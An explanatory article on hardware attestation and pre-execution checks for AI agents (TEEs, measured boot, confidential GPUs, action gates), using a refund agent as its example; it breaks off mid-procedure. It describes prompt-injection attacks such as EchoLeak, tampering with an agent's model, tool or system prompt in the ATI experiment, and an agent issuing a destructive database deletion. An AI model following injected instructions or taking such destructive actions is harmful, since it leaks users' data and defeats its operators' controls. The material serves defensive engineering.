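# Verifying AI agents and their hardware before execution

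## What is checked before an agent runs, and who checks it

A pre-execution check is any verification that must succeed before a workload starts, an owner releases a secret or an action takes effect. For AI agents, hardware can do part of this check. A processor signs a statement of what software it has loaded, another computer compares that statement with a policy, and the workload, secret or action is held until the check succeeds. These techniques predate AI agents and come from efforts to make personal computers start safely and to let companies rent servers without exposing their data to the servers' owners.

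*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, defines an AI agent as a system built on a large language model (a program that generates text) that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human intervention between steps. It plans, calls outside tools, reads and writes a lasting memory, and may hand work to other agents. The tool calls matter most here because they turn the model's text into payments, deleted files or sent messages.

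A company might use a customer-support agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds through the company's payment service. In this example, the agent runs on a rented server with a GPU, the kind of processor that large models need, and the company does not fully trust the server's operator. Even if the operator is honest, a technician with administrator access, or an intruder who has stolen that access, could read customer records, copy the payment credential or swap the agent's software for an altered version. The agent itself is also a risk because it acts on text that strangers write.

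### The machine, the workload and the action

In a machine check, the owner of data or a model examines a computer before sending it secrets. The owner does not trust the computer's operator or anyone who may have broken into the operator's systems. If the check fails, the owner does not send them. For the refund agent, the secrets are the key that decrypts the customer records and the credential for the payment service. Without them, an altered copy of the agent might still start, but it could not read the records or pay out money. Engineers use the term "key release" for sending such a key after the machine passes the check.

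The usual method is remote attestation, in which hardware gives a distant party signed evidence of what it is running. *RFC 9334*, a description of remote attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, includes a machine-learning example. A manufacturer ships devices that contain an encrypted model, and its server releases the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. The manufacturer may be protecting the model from the customer who bought the device.

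Hardware is used because software defences fail against someone who controls the layer beneath them, as Forough and colleagues point out. An operator who controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several tenants, can read a model's weights and a user's conversation unencrypted, whatever the application does. Cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but according to the survey they are 100 to 10,000 times slower, which is too slow for a large model that has to answer a waiting customer.

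In a workload check, the machine instead examines a program before starting it. The check is for whoever sets the machine's rules and distrusts the people who submit programs to it. This may be the machine's owner, its manufacturer or a public authority. If the check fails, the program does not start. The refund company could use such a check to make sure that nobody, including its own developers, can launch a build of the agent that no one has reviewed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has a broader scope. It discusses hardware that would report how much computing power a training run used, or where the machines are, and that would enforce policies on such use. Chips that require a licence before they run a workload are a similar kind of mechanism. The paper grew out of a workshop and presents the ways of building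 these mechanisms as open questions.

An action check covers a single action that a running agent proposes. The action must pass through an action gate, a component that can refuse it before it takes effect. Here the company distrusts its own agent, because the agent can go wrong even when its software is exactly what the company approved. For example, a customer's message can contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in the data an agent reads that the agent then follows. Forough and colleagues cite the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

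Das (2026), in *Computation Is Not Authority*, works through such a refund. The agent generates a call to a function named issue_refund, with an amount of 500, a customer number and a stated purpose, and the call has no effect until the gate validates it. A timeout or a network failure counts as a refusal, which engineers call failing closed. Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, adds that the decision can depend on what has happened so far. A refund of 500 that is acceptable at nine in the morning may be unacceptable at five in the afternoon because the agent has used up the day's budget. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone may submit to the IETF and that carry no IETF endorsement.

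Passing one check does not show that an agent would pass the others. *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality* (2026), another draft on the IETF's site, gives the example of a workload that generates a command to delete a production database while its environment is fully attested and operating as expected. Conversely, even a faultless gate on refunds does not stop a technician from copying customer records out of the server's memory.

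### Hashes, signatures and evidence

To identify a program exactly, people use a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always yields the same hash, changing one character yields a different one, and nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), a critique from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points out that people can use hashes to tell programs apart and notice changes, but not to judge whether a program is good.

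A digital signature shows who signed a message and that the message has not changed since. The signer keeps a private key secret and can share the matching public key with anyone. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

This does not establish who holds the public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder, and certificates can form a chain. Typically, the manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the key inside one particular chip. The verifier stores the public root key in advance and checks each signature down to the chip. It can then recognise any of the manufacturer's chips, including ones it has never checked before, but it relies on the manufacturer for all of them.

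This process ends at the lowest component, which has nothing beneath it to measure it. Engineers call this component the root of trust, or the hardware root of trust when it is built into silicon. It is typically a private key that the manufacturer fixes in the chip, together with a little start-up code that nobody can alter afterwards. Birkholz and colleagues use the term for parts about which no evidence exists, so someone, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for them.

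A chip maker can use these pieces to build a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor or accelerator whose code and data the hardware shields from the rest of the machine and from its operator. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the common technique, in which a memory encryption engine encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. A technician who copies the refund server's memory would therefore get encrypted data.

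In US Department of Defense usage, a "trusted" component is one that can break the security policy (Anderson, 2003, *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions*). If it fails, the protection fails too. Calling a component trusted does not mean that it deserves trust. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that is trusted in this sense.

When the refund agent's software loads into a TEE, the hardware calculates a hash, called the measurement, of the code and its configuration. The hardware then signs a statement containing the measurement. This signed statement is the evidence, which vendors may call a quote, a report or an attestation document. The company built the software, so it can calculate the expected measurement, called the reference value. If the measurement matches the reference value and the signature traces back to the manufacturer's root key,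 then the hardware loaded the approved build, provided the trusted computing base worked correctly. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a policy that accepts any value in a given range or set, which is useful when a company runs several approved builds at once.

Old evidence would pass the same comparison, so a dishonest operator could record a genuine statement, replace the software and then replay the statement. To prevent this, the checking party sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the hardware includes it in what it signs. A signature that covers the right nonce must have been made after the request, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older. For instance, a device may measure its software at start-up and sign the result only when a request arrives.

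### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz and colleagues divide remote attestation into roles, and most later writing on the subject uses the same role names. The attester produces the evidence. The verifier checks it against reference values and a policy, then issues a result. The relying party acts on that result. In the refund case, the attester is the rented server, and the relying party is the company's own key server, which holds the payment credential and releases or withholds it.

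The company has to choose a verifier. It can run one itself or use a service from the chip maker or the cloud operator. The architecture permits any of these, and lets one organisation fill several roles, but the options are not equally safe, because a dishonest verifier can approve a machine that should fail. If a company distrusts its cloud operator but relies on the operator's verifier, it still depends on the operator's honesty.

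Two other roles supply the verifier with information. An endorser, normally the manufacturer, vouches that a type of chip can measure and sign properly. A reference value provider, which may be the software's developer, supplies the expected measurements.

The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy. A verifier might find that a server is genuine and up to date, but the key server might still refuse it because the company has not rented it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a firm that checks the health of office laptops on its network and wants to admit only the healthy ones it owns, not every healthy laptop of a certain make. The relying party treats the attester as having failed until an acceptable result arrives.

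RFC 9334 is an informational document, not an internet standard. It records the IETF's consensus on roles and vocabulary but does not define a message format, so two products can both follow it and still be unable to exchange messages.

In this field, "compliance" means agreement with a stated policy. A verifier may report only yes or no on whether the evidence complied with its policy, and the policy contains whatever its author put there. A refund server can comply fully while the company breaks consumer law by refusing refunds it owes. The phrase "compliance handshake" describes an exchange in which evidence is checked against a policy, and is not the name of a standard. "Attestation" has two meanings. It can mean signed evidence from a chip, but RAND uses it for assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which companies collect for internal reviews and regulatory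 reports. Signed evidence from a chip covers none of those properties unless somebody has found a way to measure them.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Code in read-only memory loads a small program called the bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system, and the operating system starts applications. At each stage the running program can examine the next one before handing over control. Engineers have two designs for what happens after the examination.

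Secure boot prevents unapproved programs from running. According to the NSA (2019), the US signals-intelligence agency, the firmware on current machines first looks for a program's signature or hash in a list of untrusted values and blocks the program if it finds a match. It then checks a list of trusted values and allows the program to run if it finds a match there. A program that matches neither list counts as untrusted. The NSA adds that the machine may skip a blocked program and continue booting, so a designer who wants the whole server to stop when a program fails the check has to arrange that separately.

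Under measured boot, each stage hashes the next program, stores the hash in a protected place and starts the program whatever the hash is. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains that secure boot verifies the next component before executing it, while measured boot only records its digest (its hash) so that someone can verify the chain later. An early industry specification called measured boot "authenticated boot". According to Safari Books Online's *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, a machine that boots this way can end up in any state, but it can report which one.

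The protected place is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with special memory slots called platform configuration registers. Software cannot simply write a value into a slot. As *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux* describes, the chip combines each new hash with the one already there and stores the outcome:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

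where H is the hash function and ‖ means placing one number after the other. The final value therefore depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A malicious operating system can add entries, but it cannot remove the entry that the bootloader made about it before it started, and only a restart clears the slot.

The record's reliability depends on the code that begins it. Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM does not collect measurements itself, so other components have to supply them. MITRE's *TPM Boot Integrity* describes a scheme in which the first part of the start-up firmware does this. If an attacker has replaced that part, every later entry in the record may be false.

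Secure boot on the rented server does little for the refund company by itself, because the operator may control the list of approved programs and could add an altered operating system to it without the company seeing any difference. Measured boot gives the company a record it can judge remotely, but doesn't block anything by itself. In the machine check, the server sends this record to the company's key server, which withholds its keys if the record is not acceptable.

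### From trusted computing to confidential computing

Anderson traced the idea of a trusted start-up for modern machines to a 1997 paper by Bill Arbaugh, Dave Farber and Jonathan Smith. An industry alliance, later named the Trusted Computing Group, published its first specification in 2000. Its members included Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD, and IBM laptops containing the alliance's chip were on sale from May 2002. The chip supervised the boot in the early design, but by 2003 it only recorded the boot, and it released decryption keys if the record matched an approved state. The dispute was over who would approve that state. Anderson argued that control of a PC would pass from its owner to whoever wrote its software, so that a film company could send its films only to players that enforced its terms. Schoen accepted that attestation could expose a virus, but observed that it would also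 expose changes the owner had made on purpose, and a bank could then turn away customers whose browser it had not approved. Developers replied that owners could withhold an attestation. Schoen answered that this freedom would mean little once important services required attestation. He proposed an "Owner Override", which would have let an owner who was physically at the machine make it attest to a state of her choosing. He reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies resisted the idea.

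Schoen conceded that, with the override, nobody could send data to the computer of someone they distrusted and still control what happened to the data there. Confidential computing, the current name for work with TEEs, offers that control. Chip makers put the protected region inside the main processor, first as enclaves, which shield selected parts of an application, and then as confidential virtual machines, which enclose a whole virtual computer. Some GPUs now have a protected mode as well. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the market-research firm IDC of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. The owner shut out by the hardware is now often a cloud operator who sells the arrangement as a service. The old complaint has little force in that case, but it still applies where the owner has not agreed.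 Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to modify or extract the attestation keys, so the property that the critics attacked has become a requirement. Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) reduced the question to who picks the signing keys. Under "lockdown", the chip arrives with keys that someone else chose, and software without their approval does not start. Under "certainty", the owner chooses the keys, and the chip reports to the owner. A workload check on AI chips is lockdown in this sense if a manufacturer or a government sets its policy, even for good reasons.

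## Choosing the protected hardware and what it measures

A company that wants a machine check has to choose a TEE, and the choice depends mainly on whom the hardware must keep out. For the refund agent's rented server, the possible attackers are other customers of the same cloud, the cloud operator, the agent's own developers and people with physical access to the machine.

A company worried only about other customers may not need a TEE, because the hypervisor already keeps their virtual machines separate from its own. It should still be careful with shared GPUs. Forough and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that let one GPU tenant read the intermediate results another tenant's model had kept for a conversation, even after that session had ended.

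To keep out the cloud operator, who controls the hypervisor, the company needs memory that the hypervisor cannot read and evidence that the operator cannot sign. Intel and AMD processors can provide both, and the chip maker, rather than the operator, certifies the signing key. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon designs the hardware, runs the servers and signs the evidence. Amazon states that its staff cannot reach customers' memory on these servers, but a customer who distrusts Amazon gets no independent evidence of that. Nitro Enclaves are still useful against the company's own administrators.

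The agent's developers are harder to exclude, because a virtual machine's administrator can normally log in to it. To assure customers that its engineers cannot read their messages, the refund company needs a software image without remote login or debugging tools. Somebody outside the development team also has to review the image. Otherwise the developers supply both the software and the reference value the verifier expects, and the check will pass no matter what the software does.

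Researchers have defeated memory encryption on several current platforms by attaching equipment to the memory, so a company worried about attacks by people with physical access also needs a guarded building.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a company blog post, adds a case in which the model belongs to someone else. The model owner fears that the operator will copy the model, the operator fears that a tenant's workload contains malicious code, and the data owner fears both the operator and the model owner. A TEE does not protect the operator from the tenant, so the hypervisor still has to provide that protection. The data owner also still has to find out what the model owner's software does with the data.

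### The main platforms

Intel makes two kinds of TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and the newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). AMD's current version is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). Arm, whose designs other companies build into their chips, has TrustZone and the newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Forough and colleagues compare all of these with NVIDIA's H100 GPU, but not with Nitro Enclaves.

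| Platform | What it encloses | Whom the user must trust | Who vouches for the signing key | Is GPU memory covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of one application | Intel and the enclosed code | Intel | No |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel, including the software module that manages protected machines, and everything inside the virtual machine | Intel | Only with a confidential GPU |
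| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD, including its security firmware, and everything inside the virtual machine | AMD | Only with a confidential GPU |
| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" beside the normal operating system | The chip maker, the device maker and the supplier of the secure world's operating system | Usually the device or chip maker, since schemes differ | No |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm | The chip maker, the firmware that manages realms and everything inside the realm | The chip maker | Only with a confidential GPU |
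| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from the customer's own, without outside network access, lasting storage or login | Amazon, for the hardware, the hypervisor and their operation, and the enclosed code | Amazon | No |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | Memory and computation on the GPU | NVIDIA, and the CPU platform beside the GPU | NVIDIA | Yes |

SGX has the smallest trusted computing base of the processor platforms in the survey. The refund company could put only the payment credential and the code that uses it in an SGX enclave, so a reviewer would have little code to read. Forough and colleagues consider SGX a poor fit for a whole agent because protected memory is limited, entering and leaving an enclave takes time, and an enclave cannot cover a GPU.

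With TDX or SEV-SNP, the company can move an existing service into a confidential virtual machine with few changes, but it then has to trust much more software. The hardware offers little separation inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the agent's web library may be able to reach the payment credential too. One solution is to put the credential in its own small virtual machine or enclave.

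SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, so two agents on one server cannot share protected memory. If both need the same large model, each has to hold its own copy. Forough and colleagues describe CAEC, a research system that uses Arm CCA to share a model between two realms, which reduced their total memory use by 16.6 to 28.3%. Much of the work on agents with CCA is still at the prototype stage. TrustZone is older and far more common, but it is used in phones, cars and medical devices rather than in servers. Researchers have mostly used it to protect small parts of a model's computation.

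Some designers save protected memory by putting only the sensitive layers of a model in the processor's TEE and leaving the rest on an ordinary GPU. The survey cites TEESlice, which relies on the finding that private information is concentrated in a small share of a model's layers. It also cites a 2026 attack on designs of this type that reuse precomputed secret values to save time. The attackers recovered the weights of LLaMA-3 8B, a fairly small model, in about six minutes.

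The refund agent uses a large model and reads private messages, so the practical choice is a confidential virtual machine on TDX or SEV-SNP with a confidential GPU attached. Forough and colleagues do not rank the platforms, and they warn that most of the evidence comes from systems that answer single requests to a model. There is much less evidence on agents that call tools and keep memories.

### Why the CPU and the GPU each need evidence

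A GPU has its own memory, firmware and start-up process, and the CPU's measurement of a virtual machine includes none of them. If an attacker alters the GPU's firmware, the GPU could leak the model and every message it processes while the CPU's evidence stays the same. A genuine GPU also gives little protection if the attacker alters the virtual machine, because the virtual machine handles the customer records before and after the GPU does.

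NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires a processor with TDX or AMD's SEV. It recommends the SNP version of SEV because that version also protects against tampering with memory.

The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. According to ACM Queue, when an H100-generation GPU starts in confidential mode, one firewall blocks the CPU from the protected part of the GPU's memory and another blocks neighbouring GPUs.

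The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the GPU cannot read it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two solutions. In the older one, the virtual machine encrypts data for the GPU and leaves it in an unprotected area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Anyone on the server can read the bounce buffer, but it holds only encrypted data.

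The newer solution lets the GPU read and write the virtual machine's protected memory directly over an encrypted link. It relies on TDISP, a protocol that brings a device into the TEE, and IDE, which encrypts the link. The CPU and GPU must both support TDISP and IDE, and any switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. The company should ask its cloud provider whether the whole path supports this, because a new GPU in an older server will still need bounce buffers.

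NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains how a verifier checks the CPU and GPU. Each GPU signs a report on its own state with a private key that NVIDIA built into it during manufacture. NVIDIA's verification service checks this report and the CPU's measurements together before the company's key server releases the key to the model.

Two genuine reports are not enough, because they might come from different machines. The link between them is the software inside the confidential virtual machine. The process usually runs as follows:

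1. The CPU measures the virtual machine's start-up software, which in turn measures or checks the GPU driver.
2. The driver opens an encrypted session with the GPU.
3. Software in the virtual machine sends the verifier's nonce to the GPU and the CPU and collects a signed report from each.
4. The verifier checks both signatures, both sets of measurements and the nonce.

The CPU's evidence therefore shows that approved software collected the GPU's report. If the company leaves the driver out of the measurement, an operator could install a driver that fetches a report from a GPU that would pass verification and sends the data to a different GPU.

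Neither report identifies the language model. The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings but not the model's weights, which the GPU processes like any other data. A company that wants evidence about the weights has to measure them with software in the virtual machine.

### Using several GPUs

A large model may need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, has a mode for this called Protected PCIe. It puts eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them into one confidential virtual machine, and the evidence covers the switches as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode to gain speed. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the traffic, but suggests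 that equipment for decoding it may be hard to get.

The next generation, Blackwell, has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, and NVIDIA states that its eight-GPU B200 and B300 systems support this. Software support came later. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer reported that NVLink did not appear in an eight-GPU confidential virtual machine and was told that a later software release would enable it. The thread ends with a report that B200 systems work with the 590 series of drivers, so a buyer has to check the driver version as well as the chip.

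NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the hardware combinations tested for confidential containers, which are packaged applications that each run in a small confidential virtual machine. The list includes the H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, singly or in groups, and the RTX Pro 6000 singly, with certain AMD and Intel processors. All the GPUs in a server must be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine, so two customers cannot split an eight-GPU server under this design. If the refund agent's model fits on one GPU, the company needs a single-GPU server or must pay for GPUs it does not use.

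NVIDIA's newest generation is Rubin. Its main system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA describes it as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between the processors. These security claims are NVIDIA's own. Production is increasing, and NVIDIA names CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among the clouds where racks are running. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* includes Rubin among the supported platforms, but the list for confidential containers does not yet mention it. A verifier would need acceptable evidence from over a hundred chips before treating the rack as one machine.

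### What stays outside

Forough and colleagues sketch an agent with a single protected boundary. The boundary encloses the agent program, the model, the working memory, the credentials and the code that decides which tool calls may leave. Databases, storage, outside tools and other companies' interfaces are outside it or only partly covered.

For the refund agent, this means the evidence does not describe the machines that run the payment service and the order database. If the order database returns false records, the agent will pay the wrong refunds even if its own evidence is perfect. NVIDIA similarly notes that confidential containers do not secure the network connections between applications, fix flaws in the application, or stop an operator from switching the workload off.

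The largest gap appears when a company uses a language model through another company's API. Its own server may be fully protected, but each customer message leaves the protected memory, and the model provider decrypts it on arrival. The company also cannot hash the model's weights, because it does not have them. It can identify the model only by the name in the provider's reply, unless the provider offers evidence from its own hardware.

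Long-term memory is another weak spot. Many agents keep past conversations in a vector store, a database that finds text with a similar meaning. Forough and colleagues state that no deployed confidential-computing framework protects these stores. Encrypting the store hides its contents but does not prove that they are current. An operator could replace the encrypted disk with yesterday's copy, and the refund agent might then pay the same refund twice because its record of the first payment is gone. To prevent this, the company needs to keep a counter or transaction record where the operator cannot roll it back, for instance at the payment service.

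The operator can also see when the agent communicates, with which service, and how much data it sends. Someone watching the traffic to the payment service could estimate how many refunds the company pays without reading any messages.

### What to measure

A designer can choose among at least seven things to measure: the firmware, the operating system, the agent program, the model's weights, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tool definitions and the policy file. The hardware measures the firmware and the start of the operating system. The designer has to arrange for the rest to be measured.

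*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates several kinds of identity that people often confuse. A hash of the weights identifies a model. A hash of the system prompt helps identify an agent, which is a particular configuration of that model. A workload identity belongs to a running program or container, and thousands of workloads may run the same agent. The report warns that a workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". A company could confirm that its approved container is running even though a settings server has given that container a different prompt.

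Suppose that the refund company hashes each of these things separately. Single changes would then have the following effects.

| Change | What changes in the evidence |
|---|---|
| The operator updates the CPU's firmware | The CPU's firmware version; the measurements of the company's software stay the same |
| The operator updates the GPU's firmware | A measurement in the GPU's report |
| The company installs a security fix in the operating system | The operating system's hash |
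| A developer corrects the code that looks up orders | The agent program's hash |
| The company trains the model further on recent complaints | The weights' hash |
| An employee changes "refund up to 100" to "refund up to 500" in the system prompt | The prompt's hash |
| A developer adds a currency field to the definition of issue_refund | The tool definitions' hash |
| A manager raises the daily refund budget | The policy file's hash |
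| The payment service rewrites its code behind issue_refund | Nothing |
| A customer's message contains a prompt injection | Nothing |

The company could instead pack everything into one image with one hash. That is simpler to check, but any edit changes the hash, and the verifier cannot tell a corrected spelling mistake from a new model. Separate hashes show which part changed. They also let different people approve different parts, so the finance department can approve the policy file without reviewing the operating system.

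A changed hash does not show how important the change is. Converting the weights to a more compact number format produces a new hash, although the model may behave almost exactly as before. A setting that makes the model's choice of words more random can alter its behaviour without changing the weights' hash, so the company should include such settings in a measured configuration file.

Some data, such as customer messages, search results and the agent's growing memory, is unsuitable for measurement because it is different every time and so has no approved value. If the agent writes and runs its own code, the company can learn very little about what that code does from the hash of the program that executes it.

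### Measurements at launch and afterwards

A launch measurement covers what the hardware loads at the beginning. When a processor builds an SGX enclave, it hashes the initial code and data, and the hash is final once the enclave starts. SEV-SNP also gives a confidential virtual machine one launch measurement. TDX adds four registers that software in the running machine can extend, like the TPM slots described earlier, and Arm CCA has a similar set.

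On SEV-SNP, a company can get registers of this kind from a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the security chip. The company has to check where the virtual TPM runs, because if it runs on the operator's side, the operator controls the record. The launch measurement can cover a virtual TPM that runs inside the protected machine.

A virtual machine's launch measurement often covers less than people expect. It may include only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the operating system. The company then needs an unbroken series of checks from there to the agent. A common design works like this:

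1. The hardware measures the virtual firmware, along with the hashes of the operating system's core and of its start-up settings.
2. The settings contain the top value of a hash tree over the disk, a structure in which each hash covers several hashes below it, down to the individual blocks of data.
3. Whenever the operating system reads a block, it checks the block against the tree and returns an error if they do not match.

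If an operator alters one byte of the agent program on this disk, the machine rejects the altered block. The same technique suits model weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes, because the machine can check each block as it loads instead of hashing the entire file first.

An extendable register holds only a final hash, so the verifier also needs a log of the entries that produced it. The verifier rehashes the entries and compares the result with the signed register value. If an attacker edits the log, the two will no longer match.

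Prompts and plug-ins often arrive after the launch measurement. If the refund agent then downloads its system prompt from a settings server, the launch measurement will be the same whatever the prompt contains. The company can solve this with a loader, a small measured program that hashes the prompt and adds the hash to a register before the model receives the prompt. The key server should request evidence after the loader has added the hash and before releasing the payment credential. If it requests evidence earlier, that evidence will not cover the prompt.

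An agent may load a plug-in after launch, when it already has its credential. The loader can record the plug-in, but the record helps only if someone asks for new evidence. The company might prefer a loader that refuses any plug-in without an approved signature. The launch measurement covers the loader and its list of approved signing keys, so the company knows in advance that the agent can load only signed plug-ins, but not which ones it has loaded. The company has the same choice between recording additions and requiring signatures for guardrails that arrive after launch.

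Forough and colleagues describe Omega, a research system that extends measurement to most of an agent's parts. It runs on SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. It treats models, add-on weights and tools as untrusted until it has measured them, then combines the results into one identity that the agent includes in its messages to other agents.

### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested software that checks an agent's model, a tool and the prompt. They simulated eight organisations, each with a team of five agents that handled university business such as admissions and financial aid. Just before calling an agent's model, the software compared the running model with the approved one, a web-search tool's code with the approved code, and a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with a stored hash. It refused the request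 if any of the three didn't match.

The tests ran each attack with five language models, five wordings and three repetitions, and a panel of five models judged whether the system had stopped it. Turning on this check raised the share of attacks stopped from 0 to 100% when an agent's model was silently replaced with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, from 81 to 100% for a tampered tool, and from 27 to 100% for an altered system prompt. The rate for prompt injection stayed at 52%, as expected, because that attack doesn't change any of the values the check compares.

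The figures of 100% are not surprising, because a program that compares two values will detect a difference unless someone interferes with the program. The results without the check are more informative. GPT-3.5-Turbo did the work it was given, so its behaviour did not reveal the replacement. Altering the prompt also usually worked, because most of the models followed the altered version.

Nguyen and Husain acknowledge several limits. The checks are simple comparisons inside the same process as the agent, and no hardware signs the results. An intruder who controls the server could change the stored values or remove the check. The software identifies the tool by its module and function names, so it could miss altered code that kept the same names. It checks only the agent that first receives a request, not any agents contacted later by that agent. The simulation did not measure the program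 file, the container or the server.

The software package that Nguyen and Husain released separately does use signed reports. An organisation writes the approved model, tool list and prompt hash into its agent's identity token. With each request, the agent must send a signed report of what it is currently running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token. However, the report comes from the agent's own host, and a compromised host can sign a false one. The published results come from the simulation, not this package.

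TEE hardware could fill this gap. Measured code in a confidential virtual machine would hash the model, tools and prompt and add the hashes to a register. The processor would then sign the register's value. Nguyen and Husain suggest strengthening the design with hardware-backed attestation, but they have not built it.

### Where reference values come from

The refund company can calculate the reference values for its own software, but an outside reviewer will find them harder to confirm because two builds from the same source code often differ. The build tools may insert the current time, arrange files in a different order or download a newer version of a library.

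In a reproducible build, the developer removes these differences by fixing the time stamps, the file order and the exact version of every tool and library. Anyone with the source code can then build the software and should get an identical file with an identical hash. This lets people check that the hash in the evidence matches code they can read, although a reviewer can still overlook a flaw in that code.

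The company cannot do this for a chip maker's firmware if it has no source code. It relies instead on a manifest, a list of expected values that the manufacturer signs and publishes. NVIDIA calls its version the reference integrity manifest, and NVIDIA's verification service compares each GPU's report with it. NVIDIA has also published a guide to sharing the values in CoRIM, a common manifest format that an IETF working group developed. A manifest shows that the manufacturer approved the firmware. The check will still pass if the manufacturer approves a faulty version or someone steals its signing key.

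A dishonest supplier could also sign a special version for one customer. Public logs make this harder to hide. The supplier adds the hash of each release to a log, and customers refuse software that is not in it. The log accepts entries from anyone who follows its rules, and entries cannot be removed unnoticed. The supplier can still release a malicious version, but it has to leave a permanent public record of it. The log protects customers only if someone reads it and examines the software.

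Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in 2024 that handles requests from Apple's AI features when they are too large for a phone or laptop. Apple records the measurements of every production release in a public log and publishes the software images for researchers to inspect. A user's device encrypts its request only for specific servers whose evidence matches a release in the log. Apple also left out remote login and general debugging tools so that its administrators would have no ordinary way to read a request.

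The refund company might copy the log and the restricted image, but it can divide the work among several parties, whereas Apple makes the chips, runs the servers, writes the software and controls the devices that check the evidence. Apple's users can examine the published software, but they depend on Apple for both the hardware that produces the evidence and the device that checks it. The refund company can use, for example, Intel's processor, a cloud operator's building and its own verifier. A dishonest party would then control less of the process, but the company would have more suppliers to track.

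### Keeping the values up to date

Every legitimate update produces new measurements. If the refund company installs a security fix on Monday but adds the new reference value on Tuesday, its key server will refuse the updated agent for a day. The company can avoid this by approving the new value before it installs the update and accepting both the old and new values until every server has the update.

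The operator, not the company, decides when to update the firmware of the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and confidential mode, along with the status of the reference manifest. It advises Hopper users in Protected PCIe mode to use firmware version 1.7.0, because a fault in 1.6.0 could make a GPU disappear from the system during start-up. It also warns that users who have moved to version 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the refund company accepts only 1.7.1 and the operator installs 1.8.0 overnight, the agent will not receive its keys in the morning, and the operator cannot fix this by reinstalling 1.7.1.

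The number of software components adds to the work. NVIDIA's list for confidential containers names ten, with their versions or minimum versions. Some, such as the virtual firmware and the operating system inside the virtual machine, can affect the virtual machine's measurements. Others run on the operator's side and do not. The company should find out which components affect the measurements. Otherwise, it may wait for new reference values it does not need or miss some that it needs.

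A company can reduce the upkeep by accepting any software that has a particular developer's signature and at least a given version number. New releases then pass without a change to the policy. SGX supports this because its evidence identifies both the enclave's code and the key that signed it. But the company also accepts any harmful release signed with a stolen key. This may be reasonable for an operating system with monthly fixes. For the refund agent's prompt and policy file, which are short and determine how much money the agent may pay out, exact hashes are safer and take little effort.

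The company must also remove old values from the list. If it leaves last year's build there, a dishonest operator can run it, exploit a flaw the company has since fixed, and still present evidence that passes verification.

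## Running the check, from challenge to released key

Once the refund company has chosen its hardware and approved its reference values, it can run the machine check. The operator starts the agent's confidential virtual machine from a disk that holds the model's weights and the customer records in encrypted form. The company's key server, in its own office, holds the keys to that disk and the credential for the payment service. The company also runs its own verifier. The exchange goes like this:

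1. A small program in the virtual machine generates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public, and asks the key server for the secrets.
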